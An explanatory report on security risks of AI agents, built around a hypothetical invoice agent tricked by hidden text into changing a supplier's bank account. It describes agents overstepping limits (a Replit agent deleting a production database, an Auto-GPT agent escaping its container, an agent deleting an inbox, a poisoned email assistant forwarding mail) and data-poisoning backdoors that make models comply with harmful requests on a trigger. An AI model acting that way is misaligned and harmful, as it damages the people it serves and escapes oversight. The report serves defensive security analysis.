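A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how unpredictable it is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

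The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest one. If the attack needed a constant share of the data, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

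Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that fine-tunes its own model therefore can't count on preventing the attack by adding more clean data.

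The number 250 is much less general than the finding about shares, because it comes from one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

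The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to get 250 of them past a model maker's filters. Anthropic considers the gibberish backdoor unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. Vectra AI had found no replication of the study by 20 August 2026. For the invoice company, a rented model that approves any invoice containing a secret phrase remains a theoretical possibility.

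### A poisoned memory in an email agent

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to training data. Microsoft's AI Red Team demonstrated this on an email assistant in the 2025 paper that introduced the team's taxonomy of failure modes. The assistant could choose what to remember and look up those notes when handling later messages.

The testers sent the assistant an email telling it to remember to forward messages on a certain subject to an outside address. The assistant saved this as a note. When a message on that subject arrived later, it found the note and forwarded the message. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% of the time after the testers changed the prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory before answering.

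The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the instruction and later finds and follows it, so a success rate above 80% means that the modified assistant saved the instruction in more than 80% of cases. If the new prompt didn't affect saving, the original assistant must have saved the instruction about as often but used it less than half the time, which is largely why it was safer. Developers who improve an agent's recall may make it easier to attack without changing anything that looks like a security setting.

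The case study covers one assistant and one attack, so the percentages don't apply to other products. The poisoned note also contained an instruction, so the attack fits the description of prompt injection as well as it fits memory poisoning. Microsoft's result doesn't show how an agent would treat a note that is false but contains no instruction, such as one saying that a supplier has changed banks. The invoice agent might save such a note even more readily, because it is supposed to remember details like these.

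Vectra AI describes a technique from the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, in which attackers put text into log entries that an agent later reads while sorting security alerts. The researchers reported a 90% success rate against one coding agent in their own tests. Vectra AI classifies the technique as agent context poisoning, but it could also count as indirect prompt injection, because the harm doesn't depend on the agent saving anything.

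None of these experiments shows how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI looked for a figure in several industry surveys and in Stanford's 2026 AI Index and found none. The July 2026 version of ATLAS rates training data poisoning as "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, but rates RAG poisoning and agent context poisoning only as "demonstrated".

### A false record with no instruction in it

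The attack no longer depended on the hidden text in the invoice of 3 March once the agent had changed the bank account in the supplier's record and scheduled the €9,400 payment. Suppose the company deletes the email and installs a filter for hidden text but doesn't correct the record. A week later the supplier sends a genuine invoice without an account number, so the agent has nothing to compare with the record and pays the fraudster again. If the supplier bills €3,000 a week and complains after six weeks, the company loses another €18,000.

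Prompt injection explains how the false number got into the record but not these later payments. The agent reads a genuine invoice, looks up the supplier and schedules the payment, as its developer intended. A filter can't catch the fraudster's account number, because it looks like any other.

Data and model poisoning is the entry on the LLM list that comes closest to covering the supplier record. Someone has manipulated data, as the 2026 definition requires, and OWASP doesn't require poisoned data to contain instructions. In one scenario in the 2025 entry, a competitor creates falsified documents for training, and the model's output repeats the falsehoods. That model has learned something false, whereas no model is trained on the supplier record, and the output would be right as soon as someone corrected one field. None of the scenarios in the 2025 entry involves a record that a company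 uses to carry out its business.

The neighbouring entries fit less well. The agent looks up the record by supplier number, so an attacker has no similarity search to exploit. The record belongs to the company, so no outside component is at fault. Memory and context poisoning would clearly apply if the agent kept the false number in its own notes. It is harder to call the accounting system the agent's memory, since clerks and other programs use it too. Misinformation partly fits, because the payment is based on wrong information that looks credible. But OWASP's advice to rely on authoritative sources wouldn't help, since the accounting system is the company's authoritative source.

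ATLAS has a technique called AI agent tool data poisoning, which may be a more specific heading because the supplier record is data that reaches the agent through a tool. MITRE rates the technique only as "feasible". According to Vectra AI, the one mitigation it lists is guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs. To catch a poisoned supplier record, a guardrail would need a way to check whose bank account the record lists.

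AI threat lists could reasonably leave out such records. A clerk who paid the invoice from the same record would also send the money to the fraudster, and people would call it payment fraud. Companies were losing money to altered bank details long before they used AI agents.

The agent does change the problem, though. A clerk who has dealt with the supplier for years might wonder why it suddenly has an account in another country, but the invoice agent pays without asking. The agent also made the false entry itself, then trusted it in the next run. Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting intruders, says that all poisoning of a company's internal data starts with someone gaining write access, for example through stolen passwords or excessive permissions. In March the fraudster didn't need a password, because the company had given the agent permission to edit the record and had let anyone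 email the agent.

So the lists treat false statements as poisoning when they are in training data or in documents that an application retrieves, but a reader has to stretch a definition to cover ordinary business records. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, applies a control called "augmentation data integrity" to the stored plans that an agent uses while running. That name would suit the supplier record better than "poisoning" because it emphasizes whether the data is still correct rather than whether someone has corrupted the model.

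OWASP wrote the remedies in its 2025 poisoning entry with datasets in mind, but some of them also work for business records. The entry advises developers to track where data came from and to keep earlier versions. In the accounting system, this means recording who or what changed each bank account, when, and based on which email. The company could then require a clerk to confirm every change by calling the supplier on a number from an older contract, since the fraudster may have supplied the number on the latest invoice. The recorded history would also let the company find every payment made to the false account after 3 March.

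## How do the lists classify excessive agency?

The 2025 OWASP Top 10 defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Infosecurity Magazine gives almost the same definition for the 2026 edition, in which excessive agency rose to third place.

### Three causes

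OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, all present in the invoice agent. Excessive functionality means an agent's tools can do more than the task needs. Excessive permissions means the account behind a tool has more access to other systems than the task needs. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes important actions without an independent check.

| Cause | Fault in the invoice agent | Change that removes it |
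|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The company wanted the agent to correct suppliers' postal addresses, but the editing tool can change any field | A tool that changes only the postal address |
| Excessive permissions | The supplier lookup only reads records, but it shares an account with the editing tool that can write to every field | A read-only account for the lookup, and an account for the editing tool that can't write to the bank-account field |
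| Excessive autonomy | The agent can pay up to €10,000 into an account that it changed a minute earlier | A hold on the first payment to any changed account until a clerk confirms the change |

Any one of these changes would probably have stopped the fraud of 3 March, but each has different limits. The narrower tool has no function that the hidden text could trigger. But the account behind the tool could still overwrite bank details, so the fault would return if a developer later added a general database tool that used the same account. Unneeded tools can also stay in place by accident, as in one of OWASP's examples, where developers tried a plugin, replaced it with a better one and left the old one available to the agent.

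Restricting the account protects against every tool that uses it. The hold on payments also helps when a fraudster persuades a clerk to change the number. But it only works if the clerk who confirms the change really calls the supplier.

DCOD describes a case in which an assistant in the code editor Cursor was connected through MCP to Supabase, a database service, using an administrator's account with no limits on its scope. Someone extracted complete databases, but DCOD doesn't say whether it was attackers or researchers. An account restricted to one table would have exposed only that table.

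### A flaw that exists before anything goes wrong

Excessive agency is a condition of the application, whereas prompt injection and data poisoning are events, usually caused by an attacker. The invoice agent already had excessive agency when the company switched it on. An auditor could have found the problem by reading the list of permissions, without sending any malicious email.

Excessive agency lets bad output cause damage, whatever made the output bad. OWASP's possible triggers include a poorly written but innocent prompt, a weak model, a malicious user, a compromised tool and another agent under an attacker's control. In March the trigger was hidden text. The company would also send money to the wrong place if the agent misread a smudged scan and replaced a correct account number with a wrong one, and a filter for malicious text would not prevent that.

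The company estimates that it will lose €2,000 a year to such frauds. Suppose that misread scans also corrupt two account numbers a year, at a cost of €500 each, bringing the total expected loss to €3,000. A perfect defence against prompt injection would save €2,000 of this. Taking away the permission to change bank accounts would save all €3,000, and the company wouldn't need to know how often its model goes wrong.

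Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* defines the problem more narrowly, as a model with overly broad permissions that someone can trick into harmful actions. A developer who follows this definition might not count an agent that misreads a scan, since nobody tricked it. The difference probably matters little in practice, because Google recommends much the same remedies as OWASP.

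Excessive agency also differs from improper output handling. The March payment request would have passed most checks on the model's output because it was in the right format and named a real supplier and a plausible amount under the limit.

OWASP's three-ring diagram shows excessive agency with a dashed outline because it can be an entry point as well as make an attack worse. It can be an entry point when an agent calls a malicious tool. However, the tool itself seems to belong under supply chain, and the agent's permissions only determine how much damage the tool can do.

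### A condition in a catalogue of attacks

MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 have no obvious place for a flaw like excessive agency, because both classify what an attacker does. ATLAS accounts for it indirectly, because it also lists mitigations, and restricting permissions fits naturally among them. But a reader who starts from the attacks has to work out what each one could achieve with a particular agent's access.

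NIST's taxonomy is even less helpful, because it classifies an attack the same way whether or not the agent's permissions let it succeed. That limit is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a company that tests only against such a catalogue can miss excessive permissions. If the invoice company tested its agent against every relevant technique in ATLAS and the model resisted each time, the testers might report no findings even though the agent still had permission to overwrite 1,200 bank accounts.

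OWASP can map excessive agency only to ATLAS entries for attacks that exploit the condition or for measures against it. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, is a closer match because its entries also describe conditions.

### OWASP's remedies and Wilson's argument

Most of OWASP's remedies apply least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access a task requires. OWASP advises developers to give an agent as few tools as possible, with as few functions as possible, and to avoid open-ended tools. For example, if an application needs to write a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that can run any command, since the second could also delete files. Citadelo, a security-testing company, says these remedies changed little in 2026.

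OWASP also recommends that tools act with the user's permissions. If an employee asks an assistant to find a contract, the assistant should be able to open only the files that the employee may open. This is hard to apply to the invoice agent, because each run starts with an email from outside rather than an employee's request. The agent needs its own account, so the limits on that account matter more.

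OWASP recommends that a person approve each high-impact action. Constantin reports similar advice from Steve Wilson, who wants approval for anything that is hard to reverse. The invoice company could require approval for every payment, but a clerk who approves 400 invoices a month will soon approve them without reading them. Changes to bank account numbers might require three approvals a month. A clerk can easily restore an old account number, but the company may not recover money already sent to the new one, so it is better to check the change than the payment.

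OWASP tells developers to have the downstream system, here the accounting system, check every request against the company's rules, and not to let the model decide whether an action is allowed. Logs and limits on the number of actions come last in OWASP's advice, because they reduce the damage but don't prevent it. A limit of 20 payments a day, for example, wouldn't have stopped the single payment in March.

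Wilson argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. His other remedies include read-only tools in place of general connectors and a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and the systems it acts on. His job at the security company Exabeam gives him a commercial reason to emphasize controls around the model. Most of his advice is cheap to follow, though, and requires changes to settings more than new products; the checkpoint is the main thing a company might buy.

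His argument is convincing as advice on where to spend effort, since no known method reliably stops prompt injection. The word "hardest" is more debatable. An administrator can remove the invoice agent's access to bank details in a few minutes, but getting the finance department and the developers to agree on what the agent needs is difficult. A better model would still reduce the number of mistakes that reach the controls.

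### Does restricting an agent make it less safe?

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and close its own security gaps, and that restricting it for safety limits this ability. He thinks the solution is more agency, "pointed at the right thing".

Maccherone also objects to the usual way of containing agents. People can review and approve conventional software before use because it is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour anew in each run, so nobody can approve it beforehand. He agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to limit the damage, but he expects companies to respond with more gates and approval steps. He would rather they detected failures quickly, found the exact cause and let the system adapt.

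Dave Hayes of FusionAuth in effect replies in the same article that although a model's behaviour is probabilistic, the permissions around it can be deterministic. The accounting system can refuse every attempt to write to the bank-account field, whatever the agent's reasoning, so nobody has to predict or inspect the agent's behaviour for the rule to work. Hayes wants an agent's credentials to give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke.

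This answers Maccherone's point about unpredictable behaviour, but not his point about repair, because a rule that stops a harmful edit also stops a helpful one. An agent that notices two swapped digits in a supplier's account number can't correct them. A bad rule can also be enforced deterministically. In March the accounting system enforced its permissions perfectly, but those permissions allowed the edit.

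The amount of agency an agent needs for repair depends on which part of the job it does. To detect a wrong account number, the invoice agent only has to read records and compare them with old invoices. It could then put the payment on hold and propose a correction to a clerk. This keeps most of the benefit that Maccherone wants without letting the agent change the account number. An attacker could still use hidden text to make the agent hold every payment, but a clerk can release those payments the same day.

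Maccherone's approach suits failures that are frequent, minor and reversible, because the system can learn from the early ones. It works poorly for payments, because the company may learn of a false account number only after several payments have gone out. An agent with permission to repair its own access rules would be even more dangerous, since the same hidden text that misleads it could also cause it to widen its own access.

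### Excessive compared with what?

The word "excessive" implies that someone knows the minimum a task requires. For the invoice agent, the company can work out most of that minimum by listing the steps. The agent has to read invoices, look up suppliers and schedule payments.

Even here, it is unclear what counts as "necessary". Suppliers do change banks, and it is convenient for the agent to update the records, but a clerk could do it instead. Suppose there are 36 changes a year, each taking 15 minutes at €40 an hour. The work costs the company €360 a year, far less than the expected loss of €3,000 from leaving the permission in place. The permission was useful but not worth its risk, and judging that requires cost estimates that the task description doesn't contain.

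General-purpose agents have no fixed task. Suppose the company also gives its staff an assistant that can read mail, edit files, browse the web and run commands. On Monday an employee asks it to summarise a contract, which requires read access to one document. On Tuesday another asks it to rename 3,000 files. Nearly all of the assistant's permissions are excessive for Monday's request, but hardly any are excessive for the full range of things staff might ask. OWASP's advice to grant only the minimum necessary doesn't specify whether to judge permissions against the current request or against that full range.

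A developer can narrow the gap by granting access for one request at a time and withdrawing it afterwards. But something other than the model has to decide what access the request needs. If the assistant reads a web page and then asks for permission to delete files, text on the page may have caused it to ask. Before the assistant starts, the employee could choose from a few fixed levels of access, such as "read only" or "edit this folder", though many people would probably pick the widest level to avoid interruptions.

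A team can also measure how much an agent could do without first agreeing on how much is too much. One measure, based on Hayes's advice, is the reach and lifetime of the agent's credentials. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security recommends limiting an agent's steps and tool calls, which a team can also count. The table applies these and other measures to the invoice agent, using invented figures.

| Measure | Invoice agent now | After changes |
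|---|---|---|
| Supplier records whose bank account the agent can change | 1,200 | 0 |
| Most money that can leave in an eight-hour day before anyone looks | 50 payments an hour × 8 hours × €10,000 = €4 million | €60,000, through a daily cap in the payment system |
| Lifetime of a credential | Until someone revokes it | One hour |
| Most tool calls in one run | No limit | 15 |
| Permissions that the agent hasn't used in 90 days | 6 of 14 | 1 of 9 |
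| False changes that clerks reject when testers plant 20 | Not tested | 18 of 20 |

The second row is probably the most useful for managers. A finance director may have no opinion on whether an agent has excessive agency but can decide whether the company could afford to lose €60,000 in a day. The same measure works for an assistant with no fixed task if the team counts the files it could delete or the customers whose data it could send out.

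Unused permissions are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they are still needed. The one that remains in the table might be for correcting tax codes at the end of the year, and removing it would only create work in December. A permission that is used often can also be unsafe. An agent that changed bank accounts every day would never appear in that row, even though the company most needs to control those changes. The team also has to look at permissions in combination, since two that seem harmless alone can do damage together.

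## What does the OWASP list for AI agents add?

OWASP's second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, breaks excessive agency into narrower risks. It also adds risks that arise when agents exchange messages or when people rely on an agent's advice. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency, but its members wanted to cover agent security in more depth.

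OWASP announced the list on 10 December 2025, although its title includes the year 2026. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. The review board included NIST's lead on adversarial AI and two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team, so the list is not independent of the taxonomies those organisations publish.

The December 2025 list is the latest edition, and OWASP still used it in its round-up of incidents from July to September 2026. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which OWASP published on 10 November 2026, is a guide to building agents and doesn't replace the list.

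### Seventeen threats and ten entries

The list builds on a longer document, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), which describes 17 threats and the measures against each. A team uses it by answering questions about its agent, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The invoice agent does both, so the company would consider goal manipulation and memory poisoning, among other threats.

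At least three of the 17 threats have no entry of their own in the top ten: resource overload, actions that nobody can trace, and attacks that overwhelm human reviewers with requests. The LLM list covers resource overload under unbounded consumption, but neither list has an entry for untraceable actions. If the invoice agent keeps no record of which email led to which edit, the company can see that a supplier's account number changed on 3 March but can't connect the change to the PDF. OWASP recommends logging as a remedy, and its Agent Control Standard, announced in September 2026, is meant to show people what an agent can access, what it did and why. But a company that works only from the ten headings could still overlook the problem.

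The nearest entries in the table come from the 2026 LLM list. *Agentic AI* links several of its threats to the 2025 edition, and the remaining matches are based on the definitions.

| Entry | What it covers | Nearest LLM entry | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in emails, documents or other agents' output redirects the agent | Prompt injection | The text can change a plan that runs over many steps |
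| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Excessive agency | Harm can come from a sequence of calls that the permissions allow |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent reuses, inherits or leaks credentials | Excessive agency | Credentials pass between tasks and agents |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, prompts, MCP servers or outside agents change the agent's behaviour | Supply chain | The agent can load components while it runs |
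| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | Improper output handling | Running code is part of the agent's normal work |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content enters memory, document stores or the context window | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | The agent can take in the poison during use and carry it into later sessions |
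| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None close | Agents need a way to identify one another |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads through connected agents | None close; misinformation in part | The entry concerns how far the harm spreads |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust an agent too much and approve something harmful | Misinformation | An attacker uses the agent to get a person's approval |
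| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | None close; excessive agency in part | The agent itself becomes the threat |

The first six entries mostly extend the LLM list. The March fraud falls under prompt injection and excessive agency in the LLM list, and under goal hijack and tool misuse in the agent list. The agent list gives new names to the hidden text and the use of the editing tool, but the company would fix the same permission either way. *Agentic AI* also has some overlap among its own categories, since it mentions agent hijacking under both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

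The extra detail is more useful for attacks that develop slowly. *Agentic AI* describes gradual plan injection, in which an attacker adds small goals over time while each step still looks logical. A fraudster might email the invoice agent a new telephone number for a supplier, then a new bank account a month later. A clerk who called the number on record to confirm the new account would reach the fraudster. The LLM list's prompt injection entry covers both emails, but a tester who thinks of injection as a single hostile message would probably not try this sequence.

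Some entries won't apply to a given agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates unexpected code execution with Auto-GPT, an open-source agent. A web page told the agent to download and run a script, and the script then broke out of the container meant to isolate it. The invoice agent has no tool for running code, so its owner can skip this entry unless someone adds such a tool.

### Compromised tools and MCP servers

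The LLM list's supply chain entry covers components that developers usually choose before they deploy an application. While running, an agent may also load tools, prompts and connections to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to Sotiropoulos, agents often trust these components without strong verification.

Suppose the invoice company connects its agent to an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' VAT numbers. A developer reviews and approves the tool in May. In July an intruder takes over the server and changes the tool's description to say that every check must include the supplier's bank details. The agent reads the new description on its next run and may send the bank details. A scan of the company's own code wouldn't detect the change, because that code is still the same.

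Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests (lists of components whose origin the company can verify), fixed versions and isolated environments for third-party MCP tools. Fixing the version works well for software on the company's own computers but protects less against a remote server, whose operator can change the program without changing the version number. The company can compare the tool's description with the copy it approved in May and block the tool if they differ. But it can't see what the server does with the data, so the safest course is to let the tool receive only a VAT number.

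An attacker doesn't always have to compromise the tool. In Sotiropoulos's main example for this entry, an MCP tool for the code-hosting service GitHub returns text that an attacker has manipulated. The agent treats the text as guidance and carries out unintended operations on GitHub with its own credentials. If the tool has only passed on someone else's text, the case is at least as much an indirect prompt injection as an example of this entry. Another maker's tool wouldn't help, because it would return the same text.

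A legitimate MCP connection can also have an ordinary software flaw. The news site Claw Times reports that attackers exploited CVE-2025-59528 in Flowise, a program for building agents, to run code through the settings for a custom MCP server. The remedy is to install the vendor's patch.

Some incidents involving AI companies fit the older supply chain entry just as well. According to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), attackers compromised the open-source AI tool LiteLLM and exposed customer data and AI training information at Mercor, a recruiting startup. The OECD's AI-generated summary adds that the breach affected thousands of firms and led Meta to halt its work with Mercor. The attack as described did not require an agent to choose or load a component while running.

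### Messages between agents

The last four entries in the table add the most to the LLM list, but there is less evidence for them. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name real incidents or demonstrations for six of the ten entries. They name none for communication between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of trust, although they write of the whole list that "these are not theoretical risks".

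As an example of insecure communication, suppose the invoice company divides the work between two agents. A reading agent extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice and sends them to a paying agent, which schedules the payment. An attacker inside the company's network could forge a message from the reading agent or alter the amount in a real one. A dishonest supplier might have someone resend a copy of a valid message, so that the company pays €3,000 twice.

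Digital signatures would let the paying agent verify who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. A copied message still has a valid signature, so each message also needs a unique number that the paying agent's software accepts only once. Ordinary code can enforce both checks, whatever the models do.

These checks don't show that a message is true. If hidden text in an invoice fools the reading agent, that agent signs and sends the fraudster's account number, and the message passes the checks. OWASP's definition of the entry also mentions a lack of "semantic validation" (checking whether the content makes sense). The paying agent's software could compare the account number with the accounting record and hold the payment if they differ.

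*Agentic AI* also suggests requiring several agents to agree before a critical decision. That helps if an attacker controls one of them. But three agents that read the same invoice with the same model may all follow the same hidden instruction, and their agreement would then make the payment look safer than it is.

An attacker can also introduce an agent of their own. Sotiropoulos describes a fake agent that copies the descriptor (machine-readable description) of a real one. The other agents accept it and send it messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. The invoice company can prevent this with a fixed list of its two agents and their keys. A system meant to find and use outside agents as it runs has no such list and has to decide each time whether to trust an agent.

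### When one error spreads

A cascading failure begins with one fault or malicious event and grows as other agents act on it. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and isolate parts of the network or shut down services, so the organisation causes its own outage.

More agents don't necessarily mean more checking. Suppose three agents examine each new account number, and each misses 10% of the false ones. If they use separate sources and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the false numbers. If one agent does the checking and the other two rely on its report, 10% of the false numbers get through, and the company still has three approvals on file for each.

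*Agentic AI* describes the same effect within a single agent, which can save a false statement, retrieve it later and treat it as confirmation that the statement is true. In one scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free. In other scenarios, agents share a memory, and one false refund policy can influence every agent that looks it up.

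Cascading failure is a poor category for counting incidents because every cascade starts with something else, such as a forged message, a poisoned memory or a mistake. The entry is more useful for design, where it draws attention to the links between agents. Sotiropoulos recommends limiting the rate of actions and putting barriers between groups of agents. The invoice company expects 36 bank account changes a year, so the accounting system could block further changes after the third in a day. This would limit the spread of an error through the supplier records, even before anyone knew the cause.

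### Approval from a person who trusts the agent

OWASP's entry on human trust revives part of the overreliance entry from 2023 and adds an attacker who takes advantage of people's trust.

Sotiropoulos gives an example close to the March fraud. An assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced that verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The company has a human check, but the employee is judging the assistant's account of the payment rather than the payment itself.

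This makes human approval a weaker remedy for excessive agency. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes several ways approval can fail. A button marked "Update customer record" may directly change a live database without the approver knowing. If a system approves requests automatically after two hours, an attacker can submit one on Friday evening, when reviewers may be away. Both examples are plausible designs, not recorded attacks, but a company can check for them in an afternoon.

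The invoice company could show the clerk the old and new account numbers straight from the accounting system, next to the original invoice, and leave out the agent's explanation. A request that nobody answered would expire. Comparing the documents takes longer than reading "policy requirements verified" and pressing a button, but the clerk would only have to do it about three times a month.

Training clerks to be more suspicious is a weaker remedy. People have good reason to trust an agent that is right 99 times out of 100, and a clerk suspicious enough to check every summary would save no time by using the agent.

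### Agents that go rogue

OWASP's final entry covers agents that depart from their purpose, collude with other agents, copy themselves or take over workflows. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, gradual drift in behaviour and compromised components as causes, and says such an agent may evade monitoring. In his example, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database.

The entry combines two threats that *Agentic AI* lists separately. The first is a malicious or compromised agent in a multi-agent system, including one that passes harmful logic on to other agents. The second is misaligned behaviour, in which an agent develops a harmful strategy "without direct malicious input". *Agentic AI* doesn't fully separate the two either, because its longer description of misaligned behaviour begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

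The combination matters because the right response depends on the cause. If an attacker has compromised the invoice agent, the company should revoke its credentials, find out how the attacker got in and restore a clean copy. If the behaviour came from the model or its goals, restoring the same model with the same goals won't help, and the company would have to change the task, the model or the controls around it.

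It is also hard to tell a rogue agent from a hijacked one. A practical test is to delete the suspicious input and memory, then run the agent again on clean invoices. Normal behaviour would point to goal hijack or memory poisoning, while continued misbehaviour would suggest a problem in the model, its tools or its instructions. The test isn't conclusive, because a backdoor might wait for a trigger that the clean invoices don't contain.

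OWASP's remedies are less precise for this entry than for forged messages. *Agentic AI* notes that no cryptographic method can yet prove that a language model is in its intended state. It recommends controlled hosting, regular attacks by testers and monitoring of inputs and outputs. Sotiropoulos advises treating unusual behaviour by an agent like an insider threat. For the invoice agent, this could mean an alert whenever it calls a tool at an unusual hour or reads records that no current invoice refers to.

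### Eight incidents on two lists

OWASP (2026) published a round-up of incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026, which it does not present as exhaustive. According to Claw Times, OWASP mapped each of eight incidents to both the 2025 LLM list and the agent list.

The number of incidents that fall under several entries in the same list would be more informative. Claw Times gives OWASP's entries for only one case, a breach of Mexican government agencies, which OWASP placed under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. By the lists' definitions, at least two others probably fall under more than one LLM entry. GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI features of the monitoring software Grafana, used indirect prompt injection to open a path for extracting data. The LiteLLM compromise was a supply chain attack that exposed sensitive data. On this reading, at least three of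 the eight incidents fall under more than one entry in the LLM list alone.

The remaining incidents include an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's inbox, a data leak through an internal agent at Meta and an abuse of privileges on Google's Vertex AI platform. OWASP selected the cases, so the number under each entry doesn't indicate how common that risk is.

OWASP's mapping of the Mexican breach is odd. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development, and who exposed about 150 GB of data. Neither SC Media nor Claw Times mentions an LLM application at the agencies that could have had excessive agency. Restricting the permissions of the victims' own agents would not have stopped these attackers. Neither list has an entry for AI-assisted attacks on ordinary systems,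 because both cover the security of AI applications.

The codes can also mislead anyone who compares round-ups. Claw Times lists excessive agency as LLM06, its code in the 2025 edition, but the sixth entry in the 2026 edition is unbounded consumption. OWASP switched to the 2026 LLM list in its third-quarter round-up. A company that tracks incidents by code therefore also has to record the edition, or it will count unnecessary permissions and runaway bills as the same problem.

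### A comparison of 16 frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the agent list, ranked first overall with 65.3% coverage. It also ranked first for design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation.

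In the same abstract, Nguyen and colleagues claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. They don't explain in the abstract how they calculated the percentages, but they give averages for two weak categories and an expected minimum score of 2. The table shows how these figures fit two possible scales, assuming that each percentage is the average score divided by the highest possible score.

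| | Scale from 1 to 3 | Scale from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score behind OWASP's 65.3% | 0.653 × 3 = 1.96 | 0.653 × 2 = 1.31 |
| Data leakage, average of 1.340 across all frameworks | 44.7% | 67.0% |
| Non-determinism, average of 1.231 across all frameworks | 41.0% | 61.6% |
| Expected minimum of 2 | Middle of the scale | Highest possible score |

The scale from 0 to 2 makes little sense, because the average framework would then cover data leakage, supposedly a neglected category, better than the leading framework covers the threats as a whole. A scale from 1 to 3 fits better, but a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33.3%. If 1 means no coverage and 3 means full coverage, OWASP's result becomes (1.96 − 1) ÷ 2 = 48%.

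This means the claim about majority coverage could be true but is not certain. If the nine categories have equal weight and OWASP scores below about 1.6 in one of them, it must score above 2, the halfway point, in at least one other. OWASP could stay below half in every category only if its coverage were unusually even. The claim could more easily be true if "majority coverage" means full marks on most of the threats in a category.

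The choice of threats is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidates, and one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review. Their literature search on the individual threats was still under way when they wrote the paper. Some threats also overlap. Two, for example, concern inline suggestions that run tools without showing the user, so a framework that addresses this problem could get credit twice.

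The instructions to the model also put some frameworks at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI models, and told it not to repeat publications that included NIST's AI 100-2 and AI Risk Management Framework. A NIST document will score poorly on threats selected because NIST hadn't covered them, so a low score doesn't mean that a framework covers little of what can go wrong with an agent.

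The researchers work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was seeking US nonprofit status, and wrote the study in response to a request for information from NIST. Such requests invite people to point out gaps, which may have encouraged the researchers to look for threats that existing guidance misses. The list of threats can still be a useful source of questions. The invoice company has only one agent, so it could cross out the threats that require a second one and check how each framework deals with the rest.

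## Whose authority does an agent act with?

An agent can pass a permissions check and still use those permissions for someone who has no right to ask. Programmers met this problem decades before language models and call it the confused deputy: a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, because the compiler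 had permission to write in that directory.

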